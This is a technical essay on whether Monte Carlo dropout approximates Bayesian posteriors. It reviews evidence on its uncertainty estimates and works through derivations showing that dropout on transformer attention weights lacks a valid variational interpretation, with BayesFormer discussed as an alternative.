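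They argued that the many peaks are an artefact. The trained weights fix the positions of all the peaks at once, so those positions don't depend on which other weights would also explain the data. If the real posterior had two separate peaks, dropout couldn't place its points to match them.

The zero probability that dropout gives the true weights is a weaker objection than it sounds. Le Folgoc and colleagues contrasted it with the non-zero value they reported for Gaussian approximations, but that value is a probability density, and a Gaussian also gives zero probability to any exact setting of the weights. The two differ because a Gaussian gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the true weights, however small, while dropout gives none to a neighbourhood that contains none of its points. Le Folgoc and colleagues also reported an infinite KL divergence from the exact posterior to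 dropout's distribution, the reverse of the direction used in variational inference. But a thousand exact samples from the posterior, used for prediction, would also give the true weights zero probability and have an infinite divergence, and nobody would call them a bad approximation for that reason.

Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, argues that no single distance between an approximation and a posterior is the correct one. One can measure the distance in either direction, and between weights, functions or predictions, and the best approximation by one measure can be poor by another. He proposes judging an approximation by how useful its predictions are expected to be for a particular decision.

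By that standard, dropout in the one-weight example with 1,000 observations works well for predicting a new observation but poorly for acting on a single draw of $w$. The exact prediction is a Gaussian centred on 2 with a standard deviation of about 1. Dropout's prediction is a mixture that puts probability 0.9 on nearly the same Gaussian and 0.1 on one centred at zero. Its expected log-likelihood is only about 0.03 lower, even though its spread for $w$ is 19 times too large, because the observation noise hides most of the error. This is another reason why good log-likelihoods on regression benchmarks are weak evidence about epistemic uncertainty. An agent that acts on a single draw, however, will act as if $w$ were zero one time in ten, even though the 1,000 observations have ruled that value out.

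A second argument from Le Folgoc and colleagues explains this failure better. We can treat the mask as an extra unknown in the model, with a prior that keeps each weight with probability $p$. Dropout training then finds a single best value for the weights, and MC dropout draws the mask from its prior, whereas Bayesian inference would also update the mask on the data. In the one-weight example with ten observations and $m = 1.82$, this update lowers the weight's drop probability from 0.1 to about 3 in ten billion, but MC dropout still drops it in a tenth of the passes. Learning one $p$ for each layer partly helps, but it can't identify which units are needed to fit the data.

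### Uncertainty in the gaps between data

A user may care more about where the uncertainty is high than about its exact size. Foong and colleagues proved a serious limit on where it can be high in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If dropout acts on the hidden units but not on the inputs, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input, so on the line between any two points it can't exceed the larger of the variances at the two ends. If the variance is low at two separate clusters of data, it must therefore also be low everywhere on the lines between them.

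The proof takes one step. Write $v_i$ for the trained output weight of hidden unit $i$ and $a_i(x)$ for the unit's input, which is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant. The masks are independent, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = p(1-p)\sum_i v_i^2\,\max\big(0, a_i(x)\big)^2.$$

Each term is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other. Each term is therefore convex, and so is their sum, whatever the prior, optimiser or weight decay. With an exact posterior, the sum need not be convex, because correlations between the output weights add negative terms.

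Foong and colleagues checked that exact inference behaves differently, using a two-dimensional data set with two clusters and a network with 50 hidden units. They approximated the exact posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, and also used the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network. The results of these two methods agreed closely. In both, uncertainty was much higher between the clusters than near the data, while with MC dropout it was no higher there.

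Deeper networks are less restricted in theory. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, and dropout again not applied to the inputs, some network can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions arbitrarily closely. But Gal and Ghahramani's full equivalence requires dropout before every weight layer, including the first, and with input dropout the theorem is false at any depth. If there is a single input and $p = 0.9$, the network receives a zero in a tenth of the passes. Its output in those passes doesn't depend on the true input, so the network can't have very different means at two inputs and a variance near zero at both.

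Training also fails to find the good solutions that exist. Foong and colleagues trained networks of different depths and compared their standard deviations with those of the corresponding Gaussian processes at 300 points along the line through the two clusters. MC dropout was often ten times too confident between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at them, and adding layers didn't help. When they started training from networks whose uncertainty already had the right shape, optimising the ELBO removed that shape. This suggests that the objective is part of the problem, along with the limited family of distributions.

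Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik ran a similar comparison in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), using a wavy one-dimensional function. They trained on 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, with a gap in the middle of the range. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network with a sampled posterior became more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but MC dropout's variance stayed roughly constant across the range. In a test with two inputs and a hole in the data, its variance was again nearly constant, although its errors were large in the hole.

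They then repeated the training from different random starting weights. Each network had the same flat variance, but their predictions differed most where there were no data, so combining them gave an uncertainty profile much more like the Bayesian ones. The resemblance was even closer when they trained the networks without dropout. The improvement therefore came from the different starting weights, and dropout, if anything, reduced it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, offers the explanation that separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions, whereas common variational methods explore only the neighbourhood of one.

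This experiment has a narrow scope. In the one-dimensional tests, the dropout networks had two hidden layers of 32 units and a keep probability of 0.85. Djupskås and colleagues tuned their settings, including the weight decay, and then kept them fixed, so the prior implied by the derivation changed with the size of the data set. The dropout networks used ReLU units and the sampled Bayesian network used tanh, so they weren't approximating the same posterior. Djupskås and colleagues say more experiments are needed before rejecting the method.

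The finding that uncertainty stayed flat beyond the data conflicts with the carbon dioxide test, where it grew. The theorem for one hidden layer allows either result, since a convex variance may rise outside the data or stay constant. The carbon dioxide networks were also far larger. Evidence that dropout detects extrapolation in one network therefore doesn't show that it will in another. Neither result compensates for dropout's failure to show added uncertainty in a gap between regions of data.

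### Ranking inputs and getting the size right

Many applications only need uncertainty to rank inputs, so that a person can check the most doubtful ones. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, define an uncertainty measure for this purpose as any number that rises with the chance or severity of an error. Doubling every value leaves the ranking unchanged, so the spread of dropout predictions could be useless as an estimate of posterior variance and still be good at picking out likely mistakes.

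Weiss and Tonella tested this by rejecting predictions whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. They compared MC dropout, ensembles, a network with random weights, and plain softmax scores on several image classification tasks, using both ordinary and corrupted images. For every method, accuracy on the accepted inputs was at least as high as on all inputs, and usually much higher. An ordinary network classified 76% of corrupted MNIST digits correctly. With a threshold chosen to reject about a tenth of correctly classified validation images, most methods were over 95% accurate on the corrupted digits they accepted. Plain softmax scores also worked well on ordinary digits, so success at this task isn't evidence that a method approximates a posterior.

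Ranking can fail too. In active learning, a model repeatedly asks for the label of the input it is most uncertain about. Foong and colleagues tried this on a data set about naval propulsion, starting with five labelled points and adding fifty. They chose it because approximate Bayesian networks had already done badly on it, so it shows what can go wrong and not how often. The errors on test data, where always predicting the average would score about 1, were:

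| Method | Most uncertain points | Random points |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, one hidden layer | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| MC dropout, one hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| MC dropout, two hidden layers | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| MC dropout, three hidden layers | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| MC dropout, four hidden layers | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing points by dropout's uncertainty was three times worse than choosing them at random. The method kept selecting points from clusters it had already sampled heavily, because the network's uncertainty there didn't fall. This is the one-weight problem again, and here it makes the ranking of the uncertainties wrong as well as their size. Dropout has done better in other settings. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* lists active learning and the detection of unfamiliar inputs among its successful uses, but cautions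 that it often underestimates epistemic uncertainty and is sensitive to the dropout rate and the architecture.

Some recent evidence favours dropout on the size of its uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compares it with an ensemble of ten networks at predicting the results of simulated bumper-beam crashes. The ensemble's predictions were more accurate, but its error bars were much too narrow, with less than half the coverage they should have had. MC dropout with learned keep probabilities achieved full coverage and took a tenth as much computation to train. Full coverage shows that the error bars were wide enough, which is valuable in engineering, but they may have been far too wide. The result is a counterexample to the common assumption that ensembles always give better uncertainty estimates, though it comes from a single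 benchmark.

Ensembles can have the opposite strengths. *CLEAR* (2025), a paper on calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, distinguishes how uncertainty varies across inputs from its absolute scale. It finds that, in an earlier comparison by Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo, an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was high and low in the right places but too small overall by a very large factor.

An error of scale is relatively easy to correct with held-out data. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) suggests adjusting the noise level of Gaussian dropout after training until it gives the best log-likelihood on a calibration set. In the one-weight example, dividing the spread by 19 would make it right at 1,000 observations. But the correct factor changes with the amount of data, so one would have to calibrate again after collecting more. No single factor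 can correct a variance that is the same in a gap in the training data as it is near the data, since any factor large enough for the gap would make the error bars near the data too wide. A calibration set drawn from the same places as the training data wouldn't reveal this problem, because it would contain no points in the gap.

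## Does the argument cover dropout inside attention?

The original derivation doesn't cover attention dropout. It relies on dropping a unit having the same effect as erasing a row of a trained matrix, whose entries are treated as unknowns with a prior. The network computes an attention weight from the input rather than learning it as a parameter, so masking it doesn't amount to drawing a set of parameters. We can restore the correspondence by giving every pair of positions its own copy of a trained matrix, but the resulting Bayesian model is no longer an ordinary transformer.

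### What the derivation requires

For the argument to apply, the dropout mask must act as a draw of parameters whose prior doesn't depend on the input. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, neither the Gaussian prior on the weight matrices nor the variational distribution $q$ depends on the input. The ELBO therefore has one KL term for the whole data set, and that term matches weight decay.

Each term of the loss must also be computed with a single draw of the weights. The term for data point $n$ is $\mathbb E_q[\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \omega)]$, which contains a single $\omega$. So if the network uses the same matrix several times while processing $x_n$, the same rows must be set to zero each time. Different data points can still have different masks.

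Suppose a network multiplies its input by the same weight $w$ twice, so that an input of 1 gives $w^2$. The trained value of $w$ is 1, the target is 1, and each mask keeps the weight with probability $p = 0.9$. If both uses share a mask, the output is 0 in a tenth of the passes and the expected squared error is 0.1. If each use has its own mask, the output is 0 whenever either mask is 0 and the expected squared error is 0.19, so training with separate masks optimises a different objective.

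### The precedent of recurrent networks

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out what this means for sequences. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next:

$$h_t = \phi(x_tW + h_{t-1}U + b).$$

A recurrent network uses the same matrices $W$ and $U$ at every step. Researchers usually drew a new mask at each step for the inputs and outputs and applied no dropout to the recurrent connections, because earlier work had found that noise there built up over long sequences. Under the Bayesian reading, $W$ and $U$ are each a single unknown, so Gal and Ghahramani drew one mask per sequence and repeated it at every step, including on the recurrent connections. They pointed out that the Bayesian view implies repeating the mask, while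 the view of dropout as an ensemble of thinned networks leaves the choice open.

They applied the same rule to the embedding matrix, which has one row for each word in the vocabulary. Dropping a row removes that word wherever it occurs. In "the dog and the cat", either both occurrences of "the" are dropped or neither is.

On the Penn Treebank, a collection of about 890,000 words, Gal and Ghahramani's larger network reached a test perplexity of 73.4 with MC dropout, compared with 78.4 for the previous best single model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. They also added weight decay, which the earlier model lacked, and dropout on the embeddings, so the repeated masks weren't the only change.

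In *Pushing the bounds of dropout*, Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018) later tuned both kinds of mask carefully on the same data. Repeated masks gave slightly lower test perplexity than separate masks, 57.5 against 58.6 in a network with 10 million weights and 56.0 against 56.9 in one with 24 million. The case for repeating the mask therefore rests mainly on the derivation, which Melis and colleagues also dispute.

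### What the variants do to the attention weights

Attention dropout comes in several forms, which can give quite different results when they drop the same key. Suppose one query attends to three keys with logits of 2, 1 and 0, so the attention weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose also that $p = 0.9$ and the mask drops only the first key.

Ordinary attention-weight dropout sets the first attention weight to zero and divides the others by 0.9, giving 0, 0.272 and 0.100, which add up to 0.372. If the mask drops nothing, the weights add up to 1.111. Each weight keeps its original value on average, but in a single pass the weights usually don't add up to 1, so the output is usually not a weighted average of the value vectors.

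*DropAttention*, by Lin, Huang and colleagues (2019), restores the total by dividing the surviving attention weights by their sum, which gives 0, 0.731 and 0.269 in the example. One version drops whole columns of the attention matrix, so a dropped key disappears for every query, while the other drops individual elements, so a key can disappear for one query and remain for another. Both can also drop runs of adjacent keys, because a single missing word is easy to reconstruct from its neighbours.

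*DropKey*, by Li, Hu and colleagues (2022), is a form of logit dropout for transformers that process images. It sets the first logit to minus infinity before the softmax and draws a new mask for each query. The result is again 0, 0.731 and 0.269. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Meets Dropout under a Unified Framework*, showed that this agreement is general. If $g_i$ are the logits and $a_i$ the attention weights, then for any key $u$ that survives,

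$$\frac{e^{g_u}}{\sum_{i\ \text{kept}} e^{g_i}} = \frac{a_u}{\sum_{i\ \text{kept}} a_i},$$

because the softmax's original denominator cancels. The gradients also agree, unless the software treats the sum on the right as a constant when it differentiates.

*AttentionDrop*, by Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2025), includes hard attention masking, which multiplies each of a query's $k$ largest logits by a random 0 or 1. A dropped logit becomes zero instead of minus infinity, so its key still receives attention. In the example, dropping the first logit makes the logits 0, 1 and 0 and the attention weights 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212, so the first key gets as much attention as the third.

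| Method | Attention weights when the mask drops the first key | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1 |
| Attention-weight dropout | 0, 0.272, 0.100 | 0.372 |
| DropKey or renormalised DropAttention | 0, 0.731, 0.269 | 1 |
| Logit set to zero | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 | 1 |

Setting a logit to zero can even raise a key's attention weight. Logits of −1, −2 and −3 give the same attention weights as 2, 1 and 0, since the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Changing the −1 to zero raises that key's attention weight from 0.665 to 0.844.

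DropKey has a different side effect, which is to flatten the average attention weights. Averaged over masks, the three weights are 0.625, 0.269 and 0.106. (This excludes the one pass in a thousand that drops all three keys, which leaves the softmax undefined.) Li and colleagues proved that DropKey always shifts attention from larger weights towards smaller ones. They wanted this smoothing, but it also means that switching DropKey off changes the average attention weights. They tried two remedies on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One of their networks was 79.3% accurate without a correction, 80.2% after averaging 6,000 masked attention matrices in each layer, and 80.1% after extra training without DropKey. The averaging isn't MC dropout, because it averages attention weights inside the network instead of the network's predictions.

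### What the variants improved

The evidence for these methods is almost entirely about accuracy. In 2019, Lin and colleagues reported that dropping columns raised accuracy on customer reviews from 80.0% to 82.75%, and that dropping elements raised an English–German translation score from 27.30 to 28.32 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations). These are the best results from several settings. Without renormalisation, accuracy on the reviews fell to 78.25%, below the 80.0% achieved without DropAttention. For translation, ordinary dropout elsewhere in the network helped more, raising the score from 25.42 to 27.3 on its own, whereas DropAttention alone raised it to 26.3.

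Li and colleagues found small gains for DropKey on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. A keep probability of 0.95 raised one network's accuracy from 81.76% to 82.04%, while attention-weight dropout at the same keep probability lowered it to 81.65%. On object detection, DropKey raised average precision from 41.9 to 42.9, while attention-weight dropout raised it to 42.2.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods while fine-tuning language models with LoRA, which freezes a model and trains small matrices added to it. On four language tasks, the average score was 90.60 without dropout, 90.94 with DropAttention on columns and 91.69 with DropKey on columns. Their DropAttention treated the normalising sum as a constant when computing gradients. Because the two methods compute the same outputs for a given mask, Wang and colleagues attributed DropAttention's lower score to noise in its gradients.

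Baig and colleagues reported that AttentionDrop's hard masking raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image set, from 93.5% with ordinary dropout to 94.5%, and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.5% to 3.2%. This improvement in calibration provides no evidence that the variation between masks approximates a posterior, because regularisers often improve calibration by reducing overfitting, and the method perturbs attention only during training.

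### The analogy with a fully connected layer

The best case for extending the derivation comes from an observation by Lin and colleagues. If $A$ is the matrix of attention weights and $V$ the matrix of value vectors, the output is $AV$. This has the form of a fully connected layer, with $A$ as the weight matrix and the value vectors as the units. Masking columns of $A$ gives

$$\big(A\,\mathrm{diag}(z)\big)V = A\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(z)\,V\big),$$

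so dropping a column of $A$ is the same as dropping a value vector. This is the algebra that turned dropped units into erased rows in the original argument. Masking single elements of $A$ likewise resembles DropConnect, which masks individual trained weights and has its own Bayesian reading.

Lin and colleagues noted two differences from an ordinary layer: each unit is a vector instead of a number, and the weight matrix $A$ is "dynamically generated". The vectors cause no difficulty, since one mask entry can apply to several numbers at once. The dynamic generation is a problem because the derivation needs the masked matrix to be a fixed unknown that we learn about from the data. $A$ is different for every input, and the parameters and the input determine it completely.

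Attention weights also look Bayesian because they are positive and sum to one, and the output averages the value vectors in proportion to them, much as a Bayesian prediction averages over models in proportion to their posterior probabilities. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) compares the two formulas and concludes that the resemblance doesn't by itself make attention weights posterior probabilities. Bayesian inference accumulates evidence about hypotheses, whereas attention compares queries with keys. Even if we could interpret attention weights as probabilities, they would concern which tokens are relevant to a query, while the dropout argument is about which parameter settings are plausible.

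### Attention weights have no fixed prior

An input of three tokens has nine attention weights in each head, and an input of four has sixteen. A prior over attention weights would therefore need a different number of dimensions for each input length. We could try to avoid this by putting priors on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and deriving the distribution of the logits from them. With standard Gaussian priors, the logit between tokens with vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ has mean zero and variance

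$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left[\frac{x_iW_QW_K^{\top}x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right] = \|x_i\|^2\,\|x_j\|^2.$$

This is a legitimate prior, but it depends on the input. Doubling the length of one of two different token vectors quadruples the variance.

The KL term doesn't match either. In the original derivation, a row with trained value $m_i$ contributes a penalty of $\tfrac{p\,l^2}{2}\|m_i\|^2$, which weight decay supplies. If an attention weight $a_{ij}$ replaced $m_i$, the penalty would be $\tfrac{p\,l^2}{2}a_{ij}^2$ for every pair of positions in every input. In the three-key example with $p = 0.9$ and $l = 1$, the penalties sum to 0.23. The sum would be 0.45 if all the attention went to one key and 0.15 if the attention were uniform, so the penalty would discourage concentrated attention. Ordinary transformer training has no such penalty, since its weight decay acts on $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which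 determine the attention weights only in combination with the input.

Baig and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to justify AttentionDrop with a PAC-Bayes bound. Such a bound limits a randomised predictor's error on new data, and loosens as the predictor's distribution moves away from a prior chosen in advance. Their theorem requires a "data-independent prior", but for Gaussian noise on the logits they choose a prior that puts all its probability on the unperturbed logits, which the network computes from the data.

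The KL divergence from a Gaussian to a single point is also infinite. Their calculation multiplies infinity by zero and arrives at $-\log\sigma - 1.42$ for each logit, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is negative for any $\sigma$ above about 0.24, which is impossible for a KL divergence. The accuracy results don't depend on the bound, but the bound gives no Bayesian justification for the method.

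Another problem with hard masking is that the input determines which logits are among the $k$ largest, and so which ones the mask can affect, whereas in the original argument the masks have the same distribution for every input.

Sankararaman, Wang and Fang (2022), in *BayesFormer*, put their priors on the transformer's trained matrices instead, and removed the usual dropout on attention weights.

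### Two identical tokens

A simple case shows that the mismatch can't be fixed by choosing a cleverer distribution over the parameters. Without information about position, self-attention ignores the order of a sequence. Suppose positions $j$ and $k$ contain the same token, with the same vector $x$. For any query position $i$ and any matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$,

$$g_{ij} = \frac{x_iW_QW_K^{\top}x^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} = g_{ik}.$$

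The softmax divides both exponentials by the same total, so the two attention weights are also equal. This is true for every setting of the parameters, and therefore for every draw from any $q$, whether $q$ is a dropout distribution, a Gaussian or the exact posterior.

Independent masks break the equality when they keep one of the two keys and drop the other. With $p = 0.9$, this happens with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, so in almost a fifth of the passes the network uses attention weights that no setting of its parameters could produce. Gal and Ghahramani avoid this in their treatment of "the dog and the cat" by dropping both occurrences of a word together.

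One might object that attention weights are only intermediate results, and that a distribution over parameters could still give the right distribution of outputs. We can rule this out by repeating one token $n$ times. Each attention weight is then $1/n$, all the value vectors equal $xW_V$, and the output is

$$\sum_{j=1}^n \frac1n\,xW_V = xW_V.$$

The length $n$ has disappeared, so under any $q$ the output has the same distribution for one copy of the token as for a hundred. With attention-weight dropout, the output is instead $xW_V$ multiplied by the number of keys kept and divided by $pn$. Its standard deviation relative to its mean is

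$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pn}},$$

which is 0.33 for one copy and 0.033 for a hundred. No single distribution over $W_V$ can give both. Dropout's spread falls tenfold here simply because the input repeats itself, although the repetition provides no information about the parameters.

This example doesn't work for DropKey or renormalised DropAttention, because an average of identical value vectors is the same whichever keys remain. We can instead repeat a sequence of different tokens for these methods. For any fixed parameters, the output at a given token is the same however many times the sequence appears, since repetition multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax average by the same factor. But the noise from independent masks averages out as the repetitions accumulate, so the spread again depends on $n$ when it shouldn't.

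### What positional encodings change

Real transformers usually have information about position. If the network adds a different position vector to each token vector, two occurrences of "the" have different inputs. A draw of $W_K$ can then give them different logits, so the proof above doesn't apply.

This removes an obstacle but doesn't establish the equivalence. In the first layer of a transformer whose token vectors have 512 entries, dropout on the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ uses 1,024 random zeros and ones per head, however long the input is. Element-wise attention-weight dropout uses $n^2$ for an input of $n$ tokens, or 10,000 when $n = 100$. At $p = 0.9$ each zero or one has an entropy of about 0.325 nats, so the total is about 333 nats for the rows and 3,250 for the attention weights. A pattern computed from the row masks can't have more entropy than the masks. Row masks with the same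 keep probability therefore can't reproduce independent attention masks for inputs of more than 32 tokens, whatever the positional encoding.

Some transformers encode only the distance between two positions, and for these the identical-token argument also applies to identical pairs of tokens. In the sequence A B A B, positions 1 and 2 contain the same pair of tokens at the same distance as positions 3 and 4. Any draw of the parameters gives these two pairs the same logit in the first layer, while independent masks can drop one and keep the other.

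### Ordinary dropout elsewhere in a transformer

Much of the other dropout in transformers fails the same test. The feed-forward network applies the same trained matrices at every position, but standard dropout draws a separate mask for each token. Without positional information, two identical tokens should give identical outputs under any draw of the parameters. With 512 units and $p = 0.9$, the chance that their two masks agree is $0.82^{512}$, or about $10^{-44}$.

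An exception is the feed-forward computation after the last attention step, where each position can have its own mask. A language model's loss has one term for each predicted token, and this computation at each position affects only that position's prediction. Separate masks therefore affect separate terms of the loss, as they do for separate data points, and give an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. In earlier layers, attention combines the results from many positions before each prediction, so those positions must share a mask.

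Dropout on the inputs to trained matrices is therefore easy to fix in principle. If we repeat one mask at every position, as Gal and Ghahramani did at every time step, dropout is equivalent to erasing rows of a shared matrix. The column version of DropAttention shares masks across queries, but this doesn't fix dropout on attention weights, because there is still no trained matrix whose rows the mask erases.

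### Separate parameters for every position

Melis and colleagues reject the claim that masks must be shared across time steps. In a recurrent network with $T$ time steps, they give each step its own copy of the weights, $\omega^1, \dots, \omega^T$, with independent Gaussian priors. The approximate posterior also treats the copies as independent, but uses the same trained values for all of them. Drawing a separate mask at each step then samples each copy separately. The KL divergence is $T$ times that of a single copy and still takes the form of weight decay. They conclude that neither shared nor per-step masks are "more variational".

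*Bayesian Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Connection Sampling* (Hasanzadeh, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar construction for graph neural networks. These networks update each node by adding up information from its neighbours, and some training methods randomly drop the edges between nodes. The paper moves each edge's mask into the trained matrix that multiplies the information passing along that edge. Each edge then has its own random matrix, with a prior that does not depend on the input, although they all share the same trained values.

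The same step works for attention-weight dropout, if we think of each query–key pair as an edge:

$$\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{p}\,a_{ij}\,x_jW_V = \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j\,W_V^{(ij)}, \qquad W_V^{(ij)} = \frac{z_{ij}}{p}\,W_V.$$

The mask now sets a whole copy of the value matrix to zero, and each copy can have an ordinary Gaussian prior. Each copy belongs to a particular position, so a single draw can treat two identical tokens differently. The resulting variational problem is consistent and satisfies both requirements of the derivation.

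However, this is inference in a different model. A transformer has one value matrix per head, which applies at every position. The model that this construction approximates has a separate unknown matrix for every pair of positions, and these matrices are independent under its prior. If all the training sequences have at most 100 tokens, the exact posterior for a matrix first used at position 101 is its prior, because the data never involved that matrix. The approximate posterior gives it the trained values anyway. The network's ability to handle position 101 therefore comes from a constraint on $q$, and a more accurate approximation to the exact posterior would predict worse there.

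The same amount of weight decay also implies a different prior. With inputs of up to 1,000 tokens, there are a million copies of each value matrix, and each adds its own KL term. To keep the prior the same, we would have to multiply the weight decay on $W_V$ by a million. If we leave the weight decay unchanged, as people do in practice, the implied prior standard deviation is a thousand times larger.

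Gal and Ghahramani accepted a similar compromise when they used a separate mask for each image patch in their convolutional networks. Their work therefore contains precedents for both approaches. Separate matrices are more natural for the graph network than for a transformer, since the graph's edges can stay fixed throughout training. A transformer's query–key pairs differ with every input, and only their position numbers carry over from one sequence to the next.

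The construction doesn't extend easily to the other variants. With renormalised DropAttention, we would have to divide each surviving copy of $W_V$ by the sum of the surviving attention weights, which depends on the input. For DropKey, we could add a separate bias to the logit of each pair of positions and let dropout set it to zero or minus infinity. But a Gaussian prior has zero density at minus infinity, so the KL divergence would be infinite even if we added a little noise. Replacing minus infinity with $-10{,}000$ makes the divergence finite, but each dropped logit then adds about 50 million to it under a standard Gaussian prior.

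Melis and colleagues argued that in dropout, the approximate posterior $q$ "acts as an integral part of the model", because making it more flexible could bring it closer to the true posterior while destroying the regularisation that makes dropout useful. That description fits the construction with separate value matrices well. The construction gives attention-weight dropout a valid variational objective, but the behaviour we want from the network depends on $q$ staying far from the true posterior.

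## What does the argument yield when applied to a transformer's weights?

Applying the dropout argument to a transformer's trained matrices moves dropout from the attention weights to the inputs of the query, key and value projections. The attention logits are then random because the query and key matrices are random. Sankararaman and colleagues built BayesFormer this way in 2022. It meets the conditions of the derivation only if all tokens in a sequence use the same masks, and the paper doesn't specify whether they do. Most of its experiments measure accuracy instead of uncertainty.

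### The masks in BayesFormer

Sankararaman and colleagues treat every trained parameter as an unknown with a standard normal prior. Their approximate posterior gives each row of each matrix the mixture from the original derivation, so they put a mask on the input to each matrix:

| Part of the transformer | Usual dropout | BayesFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Word and position embeddings | Entries of the vectors, after lookup | Whole words and whole positions, before lookup |
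| Query, key and value matrices | None on their inputs | Entries of the token vectors, with a separate mask for each matrix |
| Attention weights | After the softmax | None |
| Input to the feed-forward network | None | Entries of the input vector |
| Inside the feed-forward network | Hidden units | Unchanged |

Each head in each layer has its own masks. The query, key and value projections in a head receive the same token vectors, but each projection has a separate mask, so an entry of a vector can be dropped when computing the queries but kept when computing the keys and values.

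The separate masks come from treating the three matrices as independent under $q$. One could instead stack them side by side and erase whole rows of the combined matrix, which would give all three the same mask. Gal and Ghahramani faced this choice with the LSTM, a recurrent network in which four matrices read the same input. Their test perplexity of 73.4 came from separate masks. With shared masks, perplexity was 74.1, but the model processed 50% more words per second. Both are legitimate approximate posteriors, so the Bayesian argument doesn't determine which to use.

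The paper's formal list of random matrices omits the embedding matrices, although the text describes masking them. The equations also omit the matrix that recombines the heads' outputs in a standard transformer. If that matrix has no mask, the method treats it as a point estimate, like the weights of any other layer without dropout.

### How masked projections make logits vary together

Write $z^Q$ and $z^K$ for the masks on the inputs to the query and key projections, and let $B = W_QW_K^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k}$. If both masks are shared across the sequence, the logit between query token $i$ and key token $j$ is

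$$g_{ij} = (x_i\circ z^Q)\,B\,(x_j\circ z^K)^{\top} = \sum_{a,b} z^Q_a\, z^K_b\; x_{ia}\,B_{ab}\,x_{jb}.$$

Each term pairs one entry of the query token's vector with one entry of the key token's vector, and it remains only if both masks keep their entries. At $p = 0.9$, this happens with probability 0.81.

Suppose the token vectors have two entries and $B$ is the identity matrix. The query token is $(1, 1)$ and the three key tokens are $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$. Without dropout, every logit is 2 and every attention weight is one third. If either mask drops the first entry while both keep the second, the logits become 0, 2 and 1, and the attention weights become 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245. Dropping the first entry changes the first and third logits together because both depend on it.

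In this example, the correlation between two key tokens' logits over many draws is the cosine of the angle between the tokens' vectors. The correlation is 0.71 for $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and zero for $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. A second copy of $(2, 0)$ would always have the same logit as the first. A key token $(-1, 3)$ also has a logit of 2 without dropout, but the correlation between its logit and that of $(2, 0)$ is $-0.32$.

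For a general $B$, the covariance between a query's logits for keys $j$ and $k$ is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Cov}(g_{ij}, g_{ik}) ={}& p^3(1-p)\Big[\sum_a x_{ia}^2\,(Bx_j^{\top})_a(Bx_k^{\top})_a + \sum_b (x_iB)_b^2\,x_{jb}\,x_{kb}\Big] \\ &+ p^2(1-p)^2\sum_{a,b} x_{ia}^2\,B_{ab}^2\,x_{jb}\,x_{kb}.\end{aligned}$$

The first sum comes from the query mask, the second from the key mask, and the third from both together. When $x_j$ and $x_k$ are nearly the same, all three sums are positive or zero, so similar tokens gain and lose attention together.

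Independent logit dropout lacks this structure because it decides whether to drop each key separately, even when two tokens are identical. It also removes a dropped key completely, whereas a BayesFormer logit that loses all its terms becomes zero, so its key still receives some attention.

BayesFormer with shared masks passes the identical-token test that attention dropout fails. But the exact posterior would also correlate the logits, in a way that depends on how precisely the data determine each part of the matrices. Dropout's correlations come from the trained values and a fixed $p$, so they needn't resemble the posterior's.

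### Do all tokens share the same masks?

Sankararaman and colleagues describe applying a mask to "the vectors" that enter each projection, but for a sequence of $n$ tokens this input is a matrix with $n$ rows. They don't say whether all the rows share one mask, though Gal and Ghahramani had specified this for recurrent networks. Ordinary dropout routines draw a separate zero or one for every entry of a matrix, so an implementation that used such a routine would give each token its own masks.

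Separate masks for each token would weaken the correlations but not remove them, because all of a query's logits would still depend on that query's mask. Each key would have its own mask, so in the two-entry example the correlation between the logits of two identical keys $(2, 0)$ would fall from 1 to $p/(1+p) = 0.47$. The two logits would differ in about 16% of passes, whereas any single draw of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ gives identical keys the same logit.

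The value projection has a similar problem when each token gets its own dropout mask. If the input is $n$ copies of a token with a single entry, the attention weights are all $1/n$ and the output is proportional to the average of the value masks. The relative spread of the output is the same for any $n$ if the copies share a mask, but it shrinks as $n$ grows if the masks are separate, exactly as with attention-weight dropout. Removing dropout from the attention weights therefore doesn't help if separate value masks introduce the same unwanted noise.

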